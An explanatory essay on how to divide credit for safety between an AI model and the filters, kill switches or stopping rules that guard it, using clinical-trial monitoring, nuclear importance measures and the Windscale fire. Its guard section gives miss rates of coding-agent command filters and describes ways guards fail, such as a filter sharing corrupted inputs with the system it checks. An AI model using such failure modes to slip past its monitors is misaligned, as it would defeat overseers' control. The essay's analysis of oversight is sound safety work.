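# Apportioning credit between an AI design and the stopping rule that guards it

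## Designs, guards and stopping rules

Many AI systems that could do damage run with a safeguard. A coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs on a user's computer) may have to pass each command through a filter. A robot's learned controller may have to hand over to a simpler backup when the robot gets too close to a person. If such a system runs for a year without an accident, the credit could belong to the model, to the safeguard, or to both. Medicine has the same problem, because independent committees monitor risky treatments during clinical trials and sometimes stop the trials early.

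Suppose a company runs two coding agents, A and B, on 1,000 tasks each behind the same command filter, and neither loses any data. The filter never blocked Agent A. It blocked Agent B on 30 tasks, and engineers later found that ten of the blocked commands would have wiped a database. Agent A looks like the better design, but how much that matters depends on what the company wants to do next. If both agents will keep doing the same work behind the same filter, the difference may amount to little more than lost time. If the company wants to remove the filter, use the agent on a system the filter doesn't cover, or build its next agent from this one, the difference is most of what it needs to know. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe robot policy, so logs should record the actions a robot proposed separately from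 those it executed.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a common architecture in which a gate inspects whatever an unverified model proposes and hands control to a certified fallback when it rejects something. Some engineers hope that the quality of the design then won't matter. The safety case, the argument that the whole system is safe enough, would rest on the gate, and engineers could retrain or swap the model without redoing that argument. On this view, Agent B's ten near misses are no great worry. But the paper argues that nobody had stated precisely when this hope is justified, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it.

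### Terms and a little arithmetic

The design is the system being evaluated, such as an AI model, a control policy or a drug, excluding the parts that monitor and stop it. The guard is everything that monitors the design and can halt or override it. A stopping rule is the condition, fixed in advance, under which the guard halts the design or the trial.

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems separate the design from its guard in much the same way. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, uses the standard term "equipment under control" for what needs protecting, and considers its hazards as they are before anyone adds protection. The guard's sensors and valves may physically sit inside that equipment, so the division depends on function, not location. By the same logic, a language model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests belongs to the design, because it stays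 with the model wherever the model is used, while a separate classifier that reads the model's output belongs to the guard. Sometimes the two can't be separated. Lundteigen notes that in railway signalling, safety functions are part of normal operation.

Unguarded risk is the chance of serious harm if the design ran with the guard absent. Guarded risk is the chance with the guard in place, which is what the operating record shows. The guard also has two error rates of its own. Its miss rate is the share of cases heading for harm that it fails to stop in time, and its false-stop rate is the share of harmless cases that it halts. In the simplest situation, where halting does no damage,

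guarded risk = unguarded risk × miss rate.

Without its filter, Agent B would have caused a disaster on ten of 1,000 tasks, which suggests an unguarded risk of about 1 in 100. The filter also blocked 20 of the 990 harmless tasks, a false-stop rate of about 2%. If the filter misses one dangerous case in 100, Agent B's guarded risk is 1 in 10,000. An agent with an unguarded risk of 1 in 10,000 would be equally safe with no filter. Either arrangement would complete 1,000 tasks without a disaster about 90% of the time, so we can't distinguish them by a clean record of that length. Agent B without its filter would complete 1,000 tasks safely roughly once in 23,000 attempts.

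The formula does not account for the harm that halting can do. In Lundteigen's example, an airbag that inflates during normal driving can make the driver lose control. The formula also omits how a guard's miss rate depends on the cases it meets. A filter that catches nearly all of Agent B's crude mistakes could do much worse on Agent A's rarer and subtler ones.

### How a guard works, and how it fails

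A guard has to detect a problem, decide to act, and stop the design. In Lundteigen's example of a pressurized tank, a transmitter measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a preset limit, and a valve closes. All three parts have to work, so if each fails independently one time in twenty, the guard misses about one dangerous case in seven.

Noticing fails when a sensor breaks, when its information is out of date, or when the guard depends on the same sensors as the design. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a safety filter that shares a corrupted camera stream with the planner it is meant to check, so one fault can defeat both. Deciding fails when the limit is in the wrong place, or when the person deciding is tired or stands to lose by stopping. Stopping fails when the valve sticks or closes too late, or when there is no safe state to stop in. Shutting down is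 usually right for an oil platform, but a nuclear plant must keep its cooling running, and an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches an airport.

AI guards take quite different forms. One is a filter, which overrides single actions and lets the design carry on. *Physical AI* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a filter of this sort, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, looking for things like mass deletion of files or malicious code. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed by itself, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This makes credit somewhat harder to assign, since a task may have ended well only because the filter made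 the agent abandon its first plan.

The alternative to this filter is a person who approves each command. Hyrax reported that when Anthropic compared the two, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the filter caught 937 (89%), so people missed 86% and the filter missed 11%. People's catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Earlier Anthropic figures, which Resilient Cyber relayed, put the filter's miss rate at 17% on real cases of the agent overreaching. The filter may have improved in between, or the commands in the later test may have been easier to spot. Both of the filter's miss rates are too high for even the loosest grade in the industrial standard that Lundteigen describes, which requires a shutdown function to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The strictest grade requires fewer than one in 10,000. The comparison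 is rough, because a stuck valve and a misjudged command are different sorts of failure.

The same earlier figures included a false-stop rate of 0.4% on real traffic. Because dangerous actions are rare, even this low rate can produce many more false stops than correct ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a filter with these error rates would halt nearly 50 harmless actions for every dangerous one it caught. A long list of blocks is therefore weak evidence against a design unless someone checks what was blocked.

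Another kind of guard, either a supervisor with the authority to shut things down or a literal switch, halts the whole running system. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks an operator who controls the servers can easily stop a system by cutting the power or the network connection. Vermeer doubts that the decision to stop it would be as easy, because a shutdown loses the system's owner money and weakens its competitive position. His doubts are part of a larger argument in 2026 about whether the law should require kill switches.

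A developer's promise to pause development is also a guard, though an unusual one, because it need not stop anything already running. Tests of a new model detect problems, the company's leadership decides whether to stop, and stopping means not training or releasing the next model. The organization that wants to go ahead can control every part of this guard, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that US lawmakers think safety planning cannot rest on voluntary commitments alone.

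### What clinical trials offer

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance and give each group a different treatment. The most common type, according to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has two parallel groups, often one receiving the new treatment and the other receiving the usual treatment or a placebo. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the treatment, so a large difference in their outcomes is evidence about the treatment.

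An event is the outcome the researchers count, such as a death, a stroke or a recovery. The relative risk is the share of patients who have the event in one group divided by the share in the other. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the SHINE trial, which tested intensive control of blood sugar in stroke patients. The event was a favorable outcome after 90 days. It occurred in 20.5% of patients under intensive control and 21.6% under standard control, a relative risk of about 0.95. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a gap this small could easily have arisen by chance.

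SHINE's investigators planned for 1,400 patients and four interim analyses, which are looks at the results before a trial ends. These were to take place after roughly 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 patients had completed follow-up. The investigators stopped the trial after the fourth, with 1,151 patients enrolled, because continuing was unlikely to show a benefit. Trials need interim analyses because they take a long time. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, point out that cancer trials may recruit for several years, so results start to come in while new patients are still joining. If one treatment seems to be doing worse, the interests of the next patient conflict with everyone else's interest in a reasonably definite answer.

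A monitoring board handles that conflict. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines it as a group of experts who regularly review the accumulating data and recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor, the company or institution behind the trial, sets up the board, but the board should be independent of it. Often only the board can see which group is doing better while the trial runs. It may recommend stopping because the treatment looks harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial has become futile, as in SHINE. The FDA thinks it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

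The board can only recommend. The sponsor or a steering committee normally makes the final decision. Ciolino and colleagues say that boards should generally treat statistical stopping criteria as guidelines and weigh them with everything else they know about the trial. So the guard in a trial includes the written rule, the board's judgment and the sponsor's willingness to listen.

Trials are a useful comparison for AI mainly because their plans already describe the design separately from the guard, and few AI developers publish anything that separates the two so clearly. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the plan for a randomized trial should contain. One item covers the treatment, which should be described in enough detail for someone else to replicate it. Another covers the interim analyses and stopping guidelines, including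 who sees the results and who makes the final decision to stop. An item on when to change or withdraw the treatment for an individual patient during the trial is a counterpart to the filter that overrides single actions.

The other attraction is decades of recorded decisions. Monitoring boards have been part of some trials since the early 1960s, and the records include guards that worked badly. Ashby and Machin recount a British trial of neutron radiotherapy for pelvic tumors that began in February 1986. In October 1989 an analysis meant mainly to check data quality found much higher mortality among the neutron patients. The trial had no monitoring board, so the investigators suspended randomization themselves, and a newly created board later ratified the decision. Readers can see from this account both that the treatment was doing badly and that the guard was incomplete.

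Not every trial is reported that clearly. A review of 45 trial reports from the 1980s, cited by Ashby and Machin, found explicit stopping rules in only five. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite reviews of protocols from 2016 in which just 58% made clear whether there would be a board. Even when the reporting is clear, the guard's own contribution has to be inferred. Randomization shows what happens without the treatment, but ordinary trials don't also randomize patients to have a board or go without one.

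AI systems have begun to go through trials of this kind themselves. The protocol for *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets up an independent board with three planned interim analyses. If the rate of cardiac arrests in hospital rises more than 50% above its level in the same period of earlier years (a relative risk above 1.5), the board must hold a closed review, which may or may not end in stopping the trial.

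For drugs and AI systems alike, a guard licenses an attempt when the attempt would be unacceptable without the guard but is acceptable with it. If a 1 in 100 chance of wiping a database is too high and 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, the filter licenses the use of Agent B. A guard masks a weak design when people take a good record that the guard produced as evidence for the design. The filter masks Agent B's weakness when a manager looks at the agent's 1,000 clean tasks and concludes that the filter is an unnecessary expense.

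## Ways of dividing credit between two parts of one system

Two people can agree on every risk figure and still disagree about how much credit the design deserves. Suppose a company has an AI agent that moves customers' databases from one server to another. Without a guard, the agent loses data in 20% of its runs. Engineers retrain it, and the retrained agent loses data in only 5%. They also build a filter that misses 10% of the runs heading for data loss, whichever agent it is checking. Real rates should be far lower, but these keep the arithmetic easy. The company could then run any of four systems:

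| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 2% |
| Retrained agent | 5% | 0.5% |

Retraining and the filter together lower the risk by 19.5 percentage points. If the company retrains the agent first, the risk falls from 20% to 5%, so retraining gets credit for 15 points and the filter for the remaining 4.5. If the company installs the filter first, the filter gets credit for 18 points and retraining for 1.5. The same retraining therefore gets ten times as much credit when it comes first.

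The order matters so much because the two parts would prevent many of the same losses. Suppose the original agent would lose data in 200 of 1,000 runs, and that retraining removes mistakes without adding new ones. Retraining alone would prevent 150 of the losses, and the filter alone would prevent 180. These add up to 330 because in 135 of the runs either one would have been enough. In 45 runs only the filter would have helped, in 15 only the retraining, and in the last 5 neither. The credit for the 45 and the 15 is clear, but credit for the 135 goes entirely to whichever part came first.

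Many decisions don't require settling how to divide the credit. As with Agents A and B, the right figure depends on the company's plans. It is 1.5 points if the filter will stay and 15 if the agent will run where the filter can't operate.

### Shapley values and ratios

Sometimes people do need a single split, for instance to divide a bonus between the team that retrained the agent and the team that built the filter. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could have been added. Two parts have only two possible orders, so retraining gets (15 + 1.5) / 2 = 8.25 points and the filter gets (18 + 4.5) / 2 = 11.25. In the 1,000 imagined runs, this splits the disputed 135 equally between them.

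The Shapley value is the only rule that combines four attractive properties. The credits add up to the total improvement, a part that never makes a difference gets nothing, parts that contribute equally get equal credit, and the credits from two separate jobs can be added together.

But no choice between the four systems changes the risk by 8.25 points, so the Shapley value is a poor guide to what to build next. It also depends on which agent the company started with. Unlike the filter, the agent can't be removed, so its design can only earn credit relative to another design. If the original agent had lost data in 40% of runs, retraining's share of the credit would rise from 42% to 49%, even with the same retrained agent and filter.

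If credit is measured as a ratio, it doesn't matter which part is added first. Retraining divides the risk by four with or without the filter, the filter divides it by ten for either agent, and together they divide it by 40. This works only because the filter misses the same share of each agent's mistakes, which a real filter might not.

A ratio is the natural figure for guessing how a part will perform in a new setting, where the tasks are harder and the original agent would fail more often. But it hides the size of the benefit. Retraining without the filter prevents 150 failures in 1,000 runs. A second fourfold improvement, made once the retrained agent is behind the filter, would prevent fewer than four.

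### Importance measures

Reliability engineers faced the same problem in nuclear plants, which have so many backups that very few components can cause an accident on their own. They developed scores, called importance measures, for how much each component matters. In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) pointed out that some of these scores closely resemble the Shapley value and other measures from game theory, which apparently nobody had noticed before.

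A part's Birnbaum importance is the system's risk if that part were certain to fail, minus the risk if it were certain to work. If the retrained agent behind the filter made a dangerous mistake on every run, the filter would let through 10% of them. If the agent never made one, no data would be lost, so the agent's Birnbaum importance is 10 percentage points. The filter's is 5 points, because the agent would lose data in 5% of runs with a useless filter and in none with a perfect one.

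Each part's Birnbaum importance is the other part's failure rate, so improving the agent would leave its own score unchanged and lower the filter's. Birnbaum importance would therefore be a strange way to award merit, but it does show where a further improvement would reduce risk more. Cutting the agent's error rate by one point, from 5% to 4%, lowers the guarded risk by 0.1 points, while cutting the filter's miss rate by one point lowers it by only 0.05 points.

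*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two further measures to evaluate the containment and safety functions of nuclear reactors. Risk achievement worth measures how much risk would rise without a feature, which helps engineers decide what to maintain most carefully. Engineers commonly calculate it as the risk with the feature failed divided by the present risk. The filter scores 5% / 0.5% = 10. The agent scores 10% / 0.5% = 20, but this compares it with an agent that makes a dangerous mistake on every run. Comparing it with the original agent gives 2% / 0.5% = 4, the same ratio as before.

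The other measure, risk reduction worth, shows how much a perfect version of the feature would help, and is meant for choosing what to improve. It scores the agent and the filter equally, since perfecting either would bring the risk to zero. The Fussell-Vesely measure, roughly the share of system failures in which a part was involved, also scores them equally, at 100%, because data loss requires both a mistake by the agent and a miss by the filter.

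Engineers don't expect these scores to agree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* warns that different measures give different insights, and describes leaving the final ranking of components to an expert panel. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip match measures to purposes. Someone defending a system wants to know how much the risk would fall if a part could never fail, while a saboteur wants to know how much the risk would rise if the part broke. For the filter in front of the retrained agent, the fall is 0.5 points and the rise is 4.5 points.

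Credit can also be split according to the chance that each part's failure is the one that finally brings the system down. If parts are never repaired and every order of failure is equally likely, this gives the same split as the Shapley value. That is a good reason to use the Shapley value for a rack of identical pumps, but a much weaker one for an agent and its filter, because they do different jobs and the filter always acts second.

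Much of this arithmetic assumes that parts fail independently, but Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip caution that failures in complex systems such as nuclear plants often have a common cause. In the chemical industry's layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply how often something starts to go wrong by the miss rate of each protective layer, but a layer that depends on another layer, or on whatever started the trouble, should get no credit. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists independence first among a layer's core attributes.

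Applying the rule strictly can leave a lot of real protection uncounted. Suppose that a fifth of the retrained agent's mistakes come from an out-of-date configuration file that the filter also reads. The filter misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the guarded risk is 1% + 0.4% = 1.4%. An engineer who assumed independence would report 0.5%, and one who gave the filter no credit would report 5%. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues more generally that assuming independence can be too optimistic and that ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic.

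Such layers are common. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are almost independent but share electricity, cooling water or parts of their instruments. Still, the strict rule seems a sensible default for a guard that nobody has examined closely. It may lead to an unnecessary extra layer, but that is less serious than an accident nobody planned for, which a more lenient rule could allow.

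### The backup that never had to act

If the retrained agent makes no mistakes in a particular run, the filter is on and would have worked, but it has nothing to stop. It isn't obvious whether the filter deserves any credit for the data being safe in that run.

Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The obvious test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it, and that test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw didn't break the bottle.

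Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by counting the fewest changes needed to make the outcome depend on the supposed cause. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), and anything that isn't a cause gets 0. When a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote could decide the result, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

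If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, their shares of the credit depend on how much detail the model includes. In a crude model where the bottle breaks if anyone throws, each gets 1/2. In a finer model that tracks whose rock hits, Billy gets 0. Suzy gets 1 if it's legitimate to imagine Billy's rock missing, and 1/2 if his perfect aim rules that out.

The agent corresponds to Suzy and the filter to Billy. In 950 of 1,000 runs, the retrained agent makes no mistake, and the finer model assigns the filter no responsibility for the outcome. In 45 runs, the agent makes a mistake and the filter stops it, so the filter's responsibility is 1 and the agent's is 0. In the other five, the data is lost.

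Zero seems harsh for a filter that was ready 950 times, but Chockler and Halpern's second concept, degree of blame, helps. It is the responsibility someone should expect an action to have, given what they know beforehand. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. Afterwards, that marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. Beforehand, if each is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

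The same calculation works for good outcomes. Before a run, there's a 4.5% chance that the agent will make a mistake and the filter will catch it, so the filter's expected responsibility is 0.045. This matches the 4.5 points the filter added when the company combined it with the retrained agent. I think this removes most of the puzzle, because the idle filter made that run less risky even though it didn't affect the outcome.

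The choice of model still matters, and there may be no neutral way to make it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical, which is known to affect what people call a cause. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. This gives the measure some support as a description of ordinary judgment. It is less clear that ordinary judgment is a good guide to funding safety equipment, since a budget based on responsibility after the fact would underfund any backup that rarely had to act.

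High responsibility isn't a good sign in a safety system. Chockler and Halpern note that a component has responsibility 1 when the outcome depends on it alone, so engineers who want a system to tolerate faults should ensure that no component scores high. A company that paid its teams by degree of responsibility would reward them for building single points of failure.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. The air that cooled each graphite core escaped into the open through a chimney about 400 feet tall. In 1947 a new recruit, Terence Price, worked out what a fire would release. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed the Harwell atomic research laboratory, later came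 to believe that filters were necessary. By then construction of the chimneys was well advanced, so the filters had to go at the top, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies".

The piles' designers hadn't known that graphite stores energy when neutrons bombard it. Operators had to release that energy from time to time by heating the core, and Pile No. 1 had too few instruments for this. On 8 October 1957 the operators heated the core a second time, too soon and too quickly according to the official inquiry, and it caught fire. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, writes that the fire had probably burned for two days before anyone found it, and that the operators fed it by turning up the fans. It went out after they poured in water and shut off the fans.

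The filters couldn't detect or stop a fire, so they were a guard only in a loose sense, but the same measures apply to them. The UK Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Windscale* gives an estimate that they caught 95% of the radioactive dust. By that estimate, their miss rate was 5% and their risk achievement worth was 20, because 20 times as much dust would have escaped without them. Some estimates of the share they caught are much lower.

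For iodine-131, the substance that most worried the authorities, the filters did far less, because much of it escaped as vapor. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) puts the release at 1,800 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity). Iodine-131 gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, particularly in people exposed as children. The authorities therefore banned the sale of local milk, and farmers and dairies poured away about three million liters. The paper cites an earlier estimate that a fully effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose in the nearby part of Cumbria. But some children had doses well above what they could have received without drinking contaminated milk, so the ban wasn't fully effective.

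McNally and colleagues then looked for thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020 among people born in Cumbria from 1950 to 1958. They found five cases among 4,709 births in the more contaminated areas, a rate 0.68 times that in the rest of the county. The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 1.56, so the study can't rule out a modest increase. The milk ban and the eight-day half-life of iodine-131 deserve some of the credit for the low number of thyroid cancers, and the filters were probably not the main reason for it. The filters worked very well on dust but came close to failing on iodine, and a single credit score would average the two results.

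The filters' success at catching dust also depended on how bad the pile was. If the core had been unable to burn, identical filters would have caught almost nothing in 1957, and people might still call them a folly. The historian Lorna Arnold, whose work Nuclear Engineering International summarizes, concluded that the accident had become inevitable. The large credit the filters earned is therefore also evidence against the reactor they sat on.

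### Judging only the whole system

One response is to stop dividing credit. People downwind of Windscale breathed whatever left the chimney, regardless of which component had kept the amount down. Hampshire draws a related lesson from the fire, that engineers need to examine the risks of combining several complex systems into one. On this view, the 0.5% is what matters about the retrained agent and its filter. The 135 runs that either part could have saved belong to neither, and a formula that assigns them is only a convention.

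This seems right for anyone deciding whether to keep running a particular system in a particular place. But the same design is often used in more than one place. Britain built Pile No. 2 to the same basic design as Pile No. 1, so the fire in Pile No. 1 was bad news about both, and both shut down for good. AI models spread more easily than reactors. A developer's customers can build thousands of products on the same model, and they may choose their own filters or use none.

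Suppose the company puts its agent into ten equally used products, three of which lack the filter. Of 1,000 runs spread across the ten products, 74 would lose data with the original agent, 60 of them in the three unfiltered products. With the retrained agent, the total would be between 18 and 19. Retraining therefore prevents data loss in about 55 runs per 1,000, compared with 15 when every product has the filter. Someone who judged the agent only by its record with the filter would badly underestimate the benefit of retraining.

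Growth can cause similar trouble even if every copy keeps its guard. Suppose the filter were replaced by a team of reviewers who are just as accurate but can handle only 100 dangerous runs a day. At 1,000 runs a day, they would have to stop 180 from the original agent, which is already over their limit. They would have to stop only 45 from the retrained agent, so the company could double its use of that agent and stay within the limit.

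If a developer published all four risk figures, its customers could calculate whichever kind of credit their decision requires. Usually the operating record contains only the guarded figures, so someone has to estimate the others.

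## How stopping boundaries in clinical trials work

Statisticians can calculate the error rates of a clinical trial's stopping rule before the first patient enrolls, so nobody has to estimate them from an operating record. Statisticians learned to do this because the most natural stopping rule is a bad one.

That rule is to test the results every few months and stop as soon as the difference between the treatments is statistically significant. A difference is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. Researchers who test once, at the end, will therefore find a difference that isn't there (a false positive) in 5% of trials of equally good treatments. Testing repeatedly raises that rate, because each test is another chance to get a false positive.

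Many investigators once analyzed results during a trial without any plan. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators had analyzed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none and six relied on repeated significance tests.

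### The cost of looking more than once

According to Pocock, testing at the 5% level at each of several evenly spaced looks gives an overall false-positive rate of 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with 1,000. Someone who never stopped looking would eventually find a significant difference between two identical treatments. A simulation cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gave a similar rate for five looks, 14.3%, in experiments that started with ten observations and added ten at a time.

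The false-positive rate for five looks is also sometimes given as 19% or 23%. The 19% figure is for ten looks, and 23% is the rate for five unrelated tests (1 − 0.95⁵). Looks at a single trial are related because each includes all the earlier patients, so a trial that avoids a false positive at the fourth look will probably avoid one at the fifth. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) traces the mathematics to Peter Armitage and his colleagues, including a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe. In 1974 McPherson explained it in a two-page note that doctors could follow.

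Early results are also less stable than later ones. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which both treatments succeeded 30% of the time. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. By the end of the trial, each group was about two and a half times as large, so a gap of 16 successes was no longer significant.

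### Setting the boundary

Statisticians usually express the evidence as a z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If a treatment has no effect, the z-score has a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose patients arrive in five equal batches and the researchers look at the results after each. If Z\*(1) is the z-score from the first batch alone, Z\*(2) from the second batch alone, and so on, then the z-score for all the patients up to look k is

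Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k.

A useless treatment might have batch scores of 2.2, −0.3, 0.5, −0.9 and 0.4. The running z-scores would be 2.20, 1.34, 1.39, 0.75 and 0.85. Researchers who stopped at the first value above 1.96 would announce a discovery after one batch, although the z-score for the full trial would be below that threshold.

A stopping boundary replaces 1.96 with a list of thresholds, c₁ to c₅. The trial stops at the first look where the z-score reaches its threshold in either direction. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, the thresholds must satisfy

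P(|Z(1)| ≥ c₁ or |Z(2)| ≥ c₂ or … or |Z(5)| ≥ c₅) = 0.05

when the treatment has no effect. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe how to solve this one look at a time. A statistician calculates the chance of crossing at the first look, sets aside the trials that crossed, adds another batch to the rest, and repeats. If the chances add up to more than 5%, the thresholds need to be higher.

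Many lists of thresholds satisfy the equation. The best known are these:

| Look | Share of patients | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.99 |

Pocock's threshold is the same at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k), so it starts very high and ends close to 1.96. Haybittle-Peto uses one high threshold until the final look, but its value differs slightly between versions. DeMets and Lan give 3.5 as an example, while Ashby and Machin describe P < 0.001, a z-score of about 3.3.

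In 100,000 trials of useless treatments, each of these boundaries would allow about 5,000 false positives. About 1,600 of them would come at the first look with Pocock's boundary, but probably none or one with O'Brien-Fleming.

The thresholds can be expressed as deaths in a trial of 1,000 patients, split equally, in which 30% of those on the usual treatment die. At the first look, with 30 deaths among 100 patients on the usual treatment, the new treatment would cross Pocock's boundary with 15 or fewer deaths and O'Brien-Fleming's with five or fewer. At the last look, with 150 deaths among 500, the limits would be 116 under Pocock and 121 under O'Brien-Fleming, compared with 122 in a trial with a single analysis. O'Brien-Fleming therefore makes early stopping very hard but leaves the final threshold almost the same as with a single analysis. Under Pocock, a treatment with 118 deaths at the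 last look would fail because of the earlier looks, even though none of them stopped the trial.

Pocock applied his boundary to a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, supposing five planned analyses. At the last one, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, a z-score of 2.06. This was below his threshold of 2.41, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive". It would just have crossed O'Brien-Fleming's final threshold of 2.04. Investigators can't choose between the boundaries after seeing the data, because the 5% limit on the false positive rate would no longer hold.

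Pocock's boundary also requires a larger trial. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with five analyses, researchers must plan for about 21% more patients than they would need with one analysis. With O'Brien-Fleming they need about 3% more. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) also found a markedly smaller increase with O'Brien-Fleming. But Pocock's boundary stops a trial of a highly effective treatment sooner.

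Most researchers have preferred to be strict early in a trial. According to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026), about 61% of published trials with boundaries of this kind used O'Brien-Fleming or something similar. Ashby and Machin note that this strictness can also be read as a formal statement of skepticism. Someone who starts the trial doubting that the new treatment is much better should want strong evidence before changing their mind.

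### Spending the error

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial showed both the appeal of O'Brien-Fleming and a practical problem with it. The trial compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 heart attack survivors, and its monitoring board planned seven looks at the data. DeMets and Lan report that the investigators chose O'Brien-Fleming partly because it wouldn't increase the size of the trial, and partly because the first patients in a trial may not be typical of the rest.

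At the fifth look, the z-score came close to the threshold. At the sixth, it was 2.82, against a threshold of 2.23. After a long discussion, the board ended the trial almost a year early. It had to consider that stopping would mean not finding out whether the drug still helped after five years.

Critics later pointed out that the board had met on a calendar schedule, while the boundary assumed an equal number of deaths between looks. It was also unclear what the threshold would have been at an extra meeting. These questions led Lan and DeMets to develop error spending, also called alpha spending.

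The idea is to treat the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers choose a function α(t) that fixes how much of the budget may be gone once a fraction t of the information is in. In a trial that counts deaths, t is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. The function starts at α(0) = 0 and ends at α(1) = α, the total budget. Two common choices are

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t), which resembles O'Brien-Fleming, and

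α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which resembles Pocock.

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 1.96 for a budget of 5%. Halfway through a trial, the O'Brien-Fleming version has spent about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points, and the Pocock version has spent 3.1.

If the first look comes at the halfway point, the O'Brien-Fleming version allows a 0.56% chance of a false positive, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.77. The board can then decide to meet again at 60%, even if that meeting wasn't planned in advance, and the function allows a total chance of 1.14% by that point. The statistician sets the new threshold so that the chance of crossing it but not the first one is the remaining 0.58%.

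A board could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks whenever the results came close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that such abuse could double the false-positive rate in the worst case. With the usual functions, however, even deliberately timing the looks didn't raise the rate more than could reasonably happen by accident. That seems a small risk to accept for letting a board meet when it has a reason to.

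The choice of function can matter much more. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial that tested the mechanical removal of blood clots in stroke patients. Its plan allowed the investigators to stop at the first look, after only a quarter of the patients, if the one-sided P value was below 0.0125, half of the usual one-sided budget. At that look, the patients who had the procedure were clearly doing better, with a z-score of about 2.9, and the investigators stopped the trial. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a z-score of about 4, so under that boundary the same results would have favored continuing the trial.

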